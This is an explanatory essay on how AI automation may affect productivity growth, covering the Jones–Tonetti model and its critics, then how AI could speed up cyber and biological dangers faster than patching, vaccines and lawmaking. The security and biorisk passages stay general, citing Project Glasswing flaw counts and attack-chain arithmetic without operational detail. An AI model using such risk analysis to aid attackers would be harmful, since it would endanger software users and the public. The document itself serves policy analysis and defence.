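Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the machine costs the same as the person. The gain comes later, as the machine becomes cheaper relative to the person. Suppose each costs $100 for a job today, and the machine's cost falls by 3.6 per cent a year relative to the person's. After 20 years, the machine will do the job for about half of what the person would charge.

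Jones and Tonetti therefore divide productivity growth into two parts:

productivity growth = general improvement + (machines' share of income × machines' lead)

- Productivity growth is the growth in output that additional labour and capital don't explain.
- General improvement includes people getting better at their tasks, and anything else that raises output across the board.
- Machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people at the tasks each of them does.

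For American private business between 1950 and 2023, the estimates in per cent a year are

−0.1 + (0.35 × 3.6) = 1.2

So nearly all the growth came from machines improving faster than people. The statistics had already removed the effect of better education, which helps explain the low figure for people. Jones and Tonetti also think that a graduate today would probably not be much better than a 1950 graduate at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

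They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any more tasks. At least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would have been lost. As machines made the tasks they already did in 1950 cheaper, those tasks would have taken up a shrinking share of the economy's spending, until further improvement hardly raised productivity. Machines' share of income would have fallen almost to zero, whereas it was actually 42 per cent in 2023.

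The figure is 28 per cent for agriculture, where people had a smaller role to begin with. It is 57 per cent for motor vehicles, 50 per cent for retail and 20 per cent for computers, but for those three industries the calculation assumes automation stopped in 1987, so there was less time for growth to be lost.

### A chatbot's record of automation

The accounting requires a record of which tasks machines did in each decade, and nobody had one. Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to create it. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in various years. By its estimates, machines did 33 per cent of private business tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. In an average year, machines began doing 1.7 per cent of the tasks that people still did.

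The results depend heavily on these estimates. If machines took over tasks only half as fast, the minimum estimate of their lead would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the main finding would almost disappear. The elasticity matters less, since with a σ of 0.1, stopping automation in 1950 would still remove at least 57 per cent of productivity growth.

In a January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the chatbot's estimates the key "weak link" in their results. In that version, machines' lead was 5 points or more, and stopping automation removed essentially all productivity growth. The March version, which has the 87 per cent figure, still carries a warning that the numbers may change. Its printed instructions for the car industry include a line about the share of farms that had automated a task, apparently left over from agriculture.

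The general conclusion seems more reliable than the 87 per cent estimate. Few people would dispute that machines have improved faster than unaided people since 1950, or that a tractor can't do a typist's work. But other researchers should check the list of tasks against historical records before anyone treats the estimate as a measurement.

### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to their model. New ideas make machines better, firms hand more tasks to them, output rises, and a fixed share of the extra output funds research that produces more ideas. In the slower of their two simulations, machines throughout the economy improve at the rate they have in private business since 1950, and in the faster one, at the rate they have in the computer industry.

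| | Historical pace | Computer-industry pace |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Income in 2040, relative to the old trend | 1.03 times | 2.4 times |
| Income in 2060, relative to the old trend | 1.13 times | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

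At the historical pace, growth speeds up so gradually that people might not notice for decades. Jones and Tonetti write in their introduction that it reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, though in their graph it seems to reach that rate nearer 2060. At the computer industry's pace, growth explodes shortly before 2060.

The faster simulation suggests that a growth explosion would take about 40 years even if every kind of machine began improving as fast as computers have. Its dates are not a forecast. It starts in 2020 with growth at about twice the actual trend, so the real economy is already behind the simulated one. Jones's slides from May 2026 give different numbers again, with growth of 13 per cent in 2040 for the faster case.

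Jones and Tonetti also compared three assumptions about the last tasks: people keep 3 per cent of them forever, their share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do everything. At the historical pace, growth in the 22nd century ranges from about 0.5 per cent a year to an explosion, depending on the assumption, but income is almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years.

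Whether growth explodes in the middle case depends on the strength of the whole loop, much as it does for AI research. Jones and Tonetti approximate this as

loop strength = (people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth in total output

Above one, growth explodes. The historical figures give

(0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3 = 0.98

and the computer industry's give about 2. The full model puts the historical figure at 0.95, at which growth would eventually settle at 19 per cent a year. But that assumes the population grows by 1 per cent a year forever. With a constant population, growth in this model would fade to nothing. And if machines took over 1.8 per cent of human tasks a year instead of 1.7, the approximation would give 1.02, enough for an explosion.

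The model is therefore a very poor guide to the distant future. Its prediction of a slow start is more robust, provided machines keep improving at roughly their past rate.

### The case for faster growth

Jones and Tonetti cite Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek among the economists who take explosive growth seriously. These four study how feedback loops in different technologies reinforce one another. For example, better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips help researchers improve software. Several loops together may sustain acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone.

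Improvements in software and hardware can keep growing if each leads to the other, even if they would fade separately. Suppose each 1 per cent improvement in software leads to a further 0.6 per cent improvement in software and 0.5 per cent in hardware, while each 1 per cent improvement in hardware leads to a further 0.6 per cent in hardware and 0.5 per cent in software. If neither affected the other, an initial 1 per cent improvement in software would lead to a further 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent, and would soon fade. When they do affect each other, the software and hardware improvements add up to 1.1 per cent in the next round, then 1.21, then 1.33, and the total keeps growing.

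An explosion might then start before machines can do everything. But each link has to be strong enough, and the data on software alone are too poor to show whether its loop is strong enough. Software is the fastest link, and the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe is the slowest.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti's model can't represent loops like these. It has a single stock of ideas, so an advance in AI counts the same as any other advance. He thinks AI could also change how research works, by helping scientists combine earlier results or choose better questions, but the model ties research productivity to its past behaviour.

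Coey also objects that the model assumes new ideas improve machines at every task in fixed proportions, when companies have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding them back. The redesign of lathes after high-speed steel arrived supports him. However, inventors were already working on bottlenecks between 1950 and 2023, and the historical rate of automation includes their results. So the objection implies faster growth only if AI makes inventors better at removing bottlenecks than they used to be.

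Coey's suggestion about how people use AI is harder to answer. In the model, a machine either does a task or doesn't, and better machines never make people better at the tasks they still do. If AI helps an electrician find faults more quickly, the remaining human tasks will improve faster than the 0.5 per cent a year that Jones and Tonetti assume. They chose that figure by judgement, to fit the low rates in their historical data. Coey admits that suggesting changes to a model is much easier than building a better one.

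Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, mostly accepts the model but expects automation to happen much sooner. He predicts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030 and that the economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. He argues that AI changed the old trend about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned in one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data stop between 2017 and 2023, so they would show little of this change.

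He is right that those data can't rule out a recent break in the trend. But his evidence for a break comes mainly from cognitive tests such as METR's time horizon, and he assumes that physical work will follow the same path. The evidence from robots is much weaker, since UBTech's factory model was still far less productive than a person in early 2026. Even if fully capable robots existed in 2030, companies would have to build many millions of them before they could raise growth much.

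McCluskey also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. This seems wrong, or at least overstated, because he expects other bottlenecks, such as energy, to follow. How much an energy shortage limits output also depends on how easily producers can replace energy with something else.

### Where the forecasts differ

Forecasts for the next decade also vary a lot. Jones and Tonetti cite Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Aghion and Bunel's reply that it will add 0.7. Over ten years, AI would raise productivity by about 1 per cent at the lower rate and 7 per cent at the higher one.

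*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress. This suggests that better AI benchmarks would not resolve most of the dispute.

McCluskey disagrees with Jones and Tonetti about speed, and the historical data show by how much. People still did about 19 per cent of tasks in 2023. The figures below show how long the human share would take to fall to 1 per cent if machines took over a constant share of the remaining human tasks each year.

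| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 173 |
| 4% (computer industry) | 74 |
| 17% | 17 |
| 42% | 7 |

To be doing nearly everything by 2030, machines would need to take over tasks about 25 times as fast as they have since 1950. An average across tasks also hides the hardest ones. Jones and Tonetti say people may keep some work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

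But the last human tasks delay growth only if the economy can't grow without them. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) divides work into "bottleneck" work, which is essential for unhindered growth, and "supplementary" work, which is not. It assumes that computing power can eventually do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, the economy then automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Once the bottleneck work is automated, growth comes from adding computing power, and human labour no longer limits it.

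In his model, a worker's wage ends up depending on what the computing power needed to replace that worker could earn elsewhere. If that computing power could earn $20 an hour, the worker would earn about $20 an hour too. As total output kept growing, wages would make up a shrinking share of it.

Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, so their model has no supplementary work, such as professional sport. If people insist on watching human players, sport will always need human labour, but a shortage of footballers wouldn't stop anyone from building power stations. Rewiring buildings is more likely to be a bottleneck, because factories and data centres need electricians too.

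New goods could also loosen the limit. Jones and Tonetti's list contains only tasks that people did in 1950, and an invention appears in the model as a better way to do an old task. They report that a version in which people invent new kinds of goods gave many of the same predictions. The result probably depends on how readily people would accept new goods in place of scarce ones, as Baumol's listeners accepted a broadcast in place of a concert.

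Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI makes cheaper and half on goods it doesn't affect, and workers can move freely between the two. The table shows how many times richer people become, depending on the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of goods.

| AI-made goods become | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times cheaper | 2.3 times | 5.5 times |
| 100 times cheaper | 3.3 times | 50.5 times |
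| Free | 4 times | No limit |

If AI-made goods become 100 times cheaper, people spend 91 per cent of their money on the unaffected goods when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, but 1 per cent when it is 2. People will probably accept substitutes for a film or furniture more readily than for a home in a particular city, where AI can't create more land. The overall elasticity therefore depends partly on what people want once they are richer, and past spending on computers is a limited guide to that.

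Growth in output also doesn't measure all of AI's possible benefits. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's contribution to medical research could matter more to people than its effect on the economy, if it gave them several more decades of healthy life. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, counts what people spend on medicine but not the value of the extra years. A cheap drug that prevented Alzheimer's disease might lower GDP at first by reducing spending on care.

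## What happens when dangers speed up more than defences and decisions?

The bottlenecks that delay AI's benefits may delay its dangers less. A new medicine has to pass its trials before it helps anyone, whereas a criminal who uses AI to break into a computer doesn't need anyone's approval. Asymmetric acceleration occurs when some processes speed up much more than others that depend on them or must respond to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI is likely to cause this on a large scale. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, while human decision-making speeds up far less.

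### The compressed century

One thought experiment compresses everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 into the ten years after 1925. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

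If everything sped up equally, people would also think and talk ten times as fast, and history would take the same course in less time. So MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest instead imagining a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Institutions also have schedules that are hard to speed up. In 2020, the FDA's advisers met to consider Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

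MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that fast progress would require people to make more decisions that are hard to reverse, with less time for each. They don't claim that it would be worse overall than slow progress.

### Where the estimate comes from

The estimate is based on research effort, the total amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year companies get about 10 times as much work from the same computing power and run AI on 2.5 times as much computing power. Once AI does as much research as people do, which the paper describes as likely within two decades, total research effort would grow at close to AI's rate.

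The table shows two projections for the ten years after that point.

| Yearly growth | Cautious case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computing power for running AI | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort over ten years | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

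In the paper's model, research effort must grow about 600-fold over a decade to fit a century of progress into it. The increase is so large because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. At 4 per cent a year, human research effort would grow about 50-fold over a normal century. Solving that century's last and hardest problems ten times as fast would take at least ten times that much effort, or about 500 times today's.

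MacAskill and Moorhouse round the requirement up to 1,000-fold, then multiply it by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even the cautious case exceeds the resulting 10,000-fold by a factor of 1,000. (One passage gives the cautious projection as ten billion-fold, but the figures in the paper's table multiply to ten million.)

The allowance for experiments is the weakest step, because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. In Benjamin Jones's model of research, it can't. Equipment that didn't improve could limit the speed-up to about 18 times, even if AI took over 90 per cent of human tasks. That would still be enough for a century of progress in a decade, but it means the forecast depends much more on how many tasks AI can take over than on the millions and trillions in the table.

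The paper replies that AI could reuse old data, run simulations, design much better experiments and eventually direct robots. It also points out that overall progress is an average, so fast fields can make up for slow ones. But a high average doesn't resolve the worry that dangers will speed up more than defences. A decade with a century's progress in software and ten years' progress in medicine could bring many new threats to health without the means to treat them.

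The fast case, unlike the cautious one, also depends on AI improving its own algorithms in a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this loop had not yet begun.

### One broken link

Charles Jones gives another reason why harm might come before the benefits. Large economic gains require AI to automate nearly all the weak links in production, but an attacker can disable a system that needs every link by breaking just one. His example is someone using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

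Suppose a system has 100 essential parts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is 63 per cent. If AI makes half of the parts perfectly safe, the chance is still about 40 per cent.

The argument is weaker for systems with spare parts or backups, since breaking one link then does less damage. Attackers also depend on chains of their own, so weak links help whichever side can find and break the other's. If an attack has five steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 3 per cent of the time. If AI raises each step to 90 per cent, the attack succeeds 59 per cent of the time. If defenders can then cut a single step to 10 per cent, it succeeds less than 7 per cent of the time.

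Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance is more hopeful in its summary of a talk on Jones and Tonetti's model. It says weak links may delay explosive growth by 75 years, which could give people time to deal with inequality and the risks of AI. This delay is reassuring about dangers that come from explosive growth, but attacks on software don't depend on such growth.

### Finding and repairing software flaws

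Computer security provides the best evidence so far, because AI finds many flaws and counts of the repairs are public. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before similar models became widely available. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first few weeks. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. Volunteers maintain many of them.

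According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), progress in security used to be limited by finding flaws, but is now limited by how fast people can verify, report and repair them. The table shows this for open-source projects, using the May counts of reports and patches (program changes that repair flaws) relayed by Openwall (2026) and the November counts from Anthropic (2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
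|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that AI found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one tripled. Anthropic reported an average of 21 flaws a day, while maintainers patched about 3. At that rate of patching, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

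The real backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers decide that some flaws aren't worth fixing and repair others without announcing it. But most of the possible flaws have not reached maintainers. Outside security firms had reviewed only about one in six by November. They confirmed 94 per cent of those as real, though Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix.

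The security company VulnCheck is more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 in Anthropic's headline count. Neither source explains the difference, but by either count, most of the reported flaws remain unpatched. VulnCheck also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found evidence of exploitation for only two. This is good evidence that the discoveries had not yet led to a wave of attacks, but weaker evidence about the future, because Anthropic had restricted access to the model and attackers don't always leave traces.

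Slow repair also makes these claims harder to check. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic says it withholds them because publishing a flaw before users have the patch would put those users at risk.

Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the slowest cases. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

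Users then have to install the patch, and Anthropic's counts don't measure how long that takes. By convention, researchers wait about 45 days after a patch appears before publishing details of the flaw, but many users take longer than that to install the patch. Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw in March 2017, and 59 days later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals.

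AI-written repairs seem to have narrowed the gap for companies that control their own code. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model in the Firefox version two releases before. The figure for businesses is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many remained.

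In open-source projects, AI can write a patch just as quickly, but the patch has to wait for review like other AI-written code, because a maintainer must understand it and check that it doesn't break anything. Sending maintainers unchecked reports doesn't remove this bottleneck either. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess the other nine.

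Anthropic expects software to become much safer eventually, because developers will catch flaws before releasing a program. This is plausible, since a repair protects everyone who installs it and an existing program has a finite number of flaws. But AI is also helping programmers write far more code, which will contain new flaws.

### Threats from biology

In biology, attackers and defenders both face slow physical work. AI could help somebody design a dangerous organism, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects rapid progress to reduce the expertise and money needed to make one. AI could also help design a vaccine, but Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took only two days to design and most of a year to test and authorise. Distribution took even longer. At the end of 2021, about 40 per cent of people worldwide, and over 90 per cent in low-income countries, had not had a dose of any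 Covid-19 vaccine.

A contagious organism spreads by itself, but defenders may have to make billions of vaccine doses. The 100 Days Mission, an international effort, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If cases doubled every week, they would grow about 20,000-fold in that time. If masks and cleaner air slowed the doubling to once every three weeks, cases would grow only 27-fold. Defences that work against many diseases and are in place beforehand could therefore save more lives than designing the vaccine faster.

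The difficulty of laboratory work slows attackers too. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI models from mid-2025 gave laboratory novices no clear benefit on the main tasks. An attacker also has to obtain materials and equipment without attracting attention, and can't easily find out whether an organism would spread among people. These obstacles offer less protection against trained scientists or a government programme. Automated laboratories could reduce that protection further if their operators don't check what customers ask for.

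### New models and new laws

Lawmaking is much slower than AI development. Between February 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, an average of one every 12 weeks. The table shows how long three AI laws took.

| Law | Proposed | Signed | Duties for advanced models begin | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
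| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |

At one model every 12 weeks, Anthropic would introduce about four while California passed its law and eight while New York passed its own. California's law took about a year, but the process took nearly two years counting from a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

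The EU's AI Act shows how a long lawmaking process can miss a new technology. The first draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add such rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk uses because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

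A law doesn't need rewriting for each new model, so counting models exaggerates the problem of slow lawmaking. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, whichever model is involved. The delay matters most when a model can do something lawmakers did not expect. Glasswing's partners found 10,000 serious flaws within about six weeks. No legislature could have passed a law in that time, though an agency that already had the necessary powers could have acted.

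### Slowing AI down

Slower AI progress would give defenders and governments more time, and some heads of AI companies said in 2026 that they would welcome it. At the World Economic Forum that January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a somewhat slower pace would be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei said he would also prefer more time, but that rival countries were building the same technology at a similar speed.

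The main objection to one country slowing down alone is that its safety rules would help countries without them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that rules such as compulsory testing before release would probably need international agreement for this reason. They suggest that a leading country could build a large enough lead to slow down safely, and promise to share the benefits with those behind it. Rivals might not believe the promise, and the race to build the lead could itself speed up AI.

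The other suggestion is to speed up AI now, so that progress is spread over a longer period and there is less room for sudden improvement later. People would get good AI advice earlier, but the first dangers would also come sooner. This seems risky while software maintainers are already falling behind.

Slowing down helps only if somebody uses the extra time. If maintainers kept patching at their May-to-November pace, a six-month pause in finding new flaws would let them fix about 590 of the 4,458 waiting. A pause would also delay useful applications of AI, including medical research and tools for finding flaws before attackers do.

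### Speeding up defenders and governments

Governments could use AI to help officials understand new developments, compare options and negotiate agreements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends paying technical experts in government more and removing rules that make AI needlessly hard for officials to use. It proposes agreeing in advance on a sign that the period of rapid change has begun, such as AI automating half of the work of machine-learning researchers. Governments could then prepare measures before they need them, which might avoid months of argument over whether the situation is serious.

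Extra help for software maintainers would probably achieve more than finding further flaws. Anthropic has partnered with an open-source security foundation to help maintainers process reports. But people who know a program well are scarce, and new volunteers need time to learn it.

Faster government may give people less time to object, and officials who rely on AI advice may be unable to tell when it is wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that automated armies and bureaucracies could help a dictator, who now needs the cooperation of many people who might refuse. Speeding up advice while leaving decisions to people avoids some of this risk, but human attention remains a bottleneck.

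### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2002 trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a strategy he called "differential technological development". It doesn't require slowing all of AI, and a government or charity can pay for protective work without waiting for its rivals to agree.

Project Glasswing applied this idea by giving defenders a powerful model first. Anthropic said in May that many companies would soon have similar models, so the head start was temporary. The repair figures suggest that large companies used it much better than volunteers could.

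It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. A tool that finds flaws helps whoever uses it, attacker or defender. Surveillance can help a government catch terrorists or find its critics. Even a purely defensive system can make war more likely. A country with a missile defence that worked could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might feel pressure to strike before the system was ready.

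The case for building defences early is strongest for those with little use in an attack. For biology, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiles of protective equipment, systems that detect new diseases early and lamps that disinfect indoor air with far-ultraviolet light. These have to be manufactured and installed, which AI can't yet speed up much, so they would do the most good if governments ordered them before a threat appeared. Funding is hard to find because a successful defence prevents the disaster that would have shown it was worth the money.
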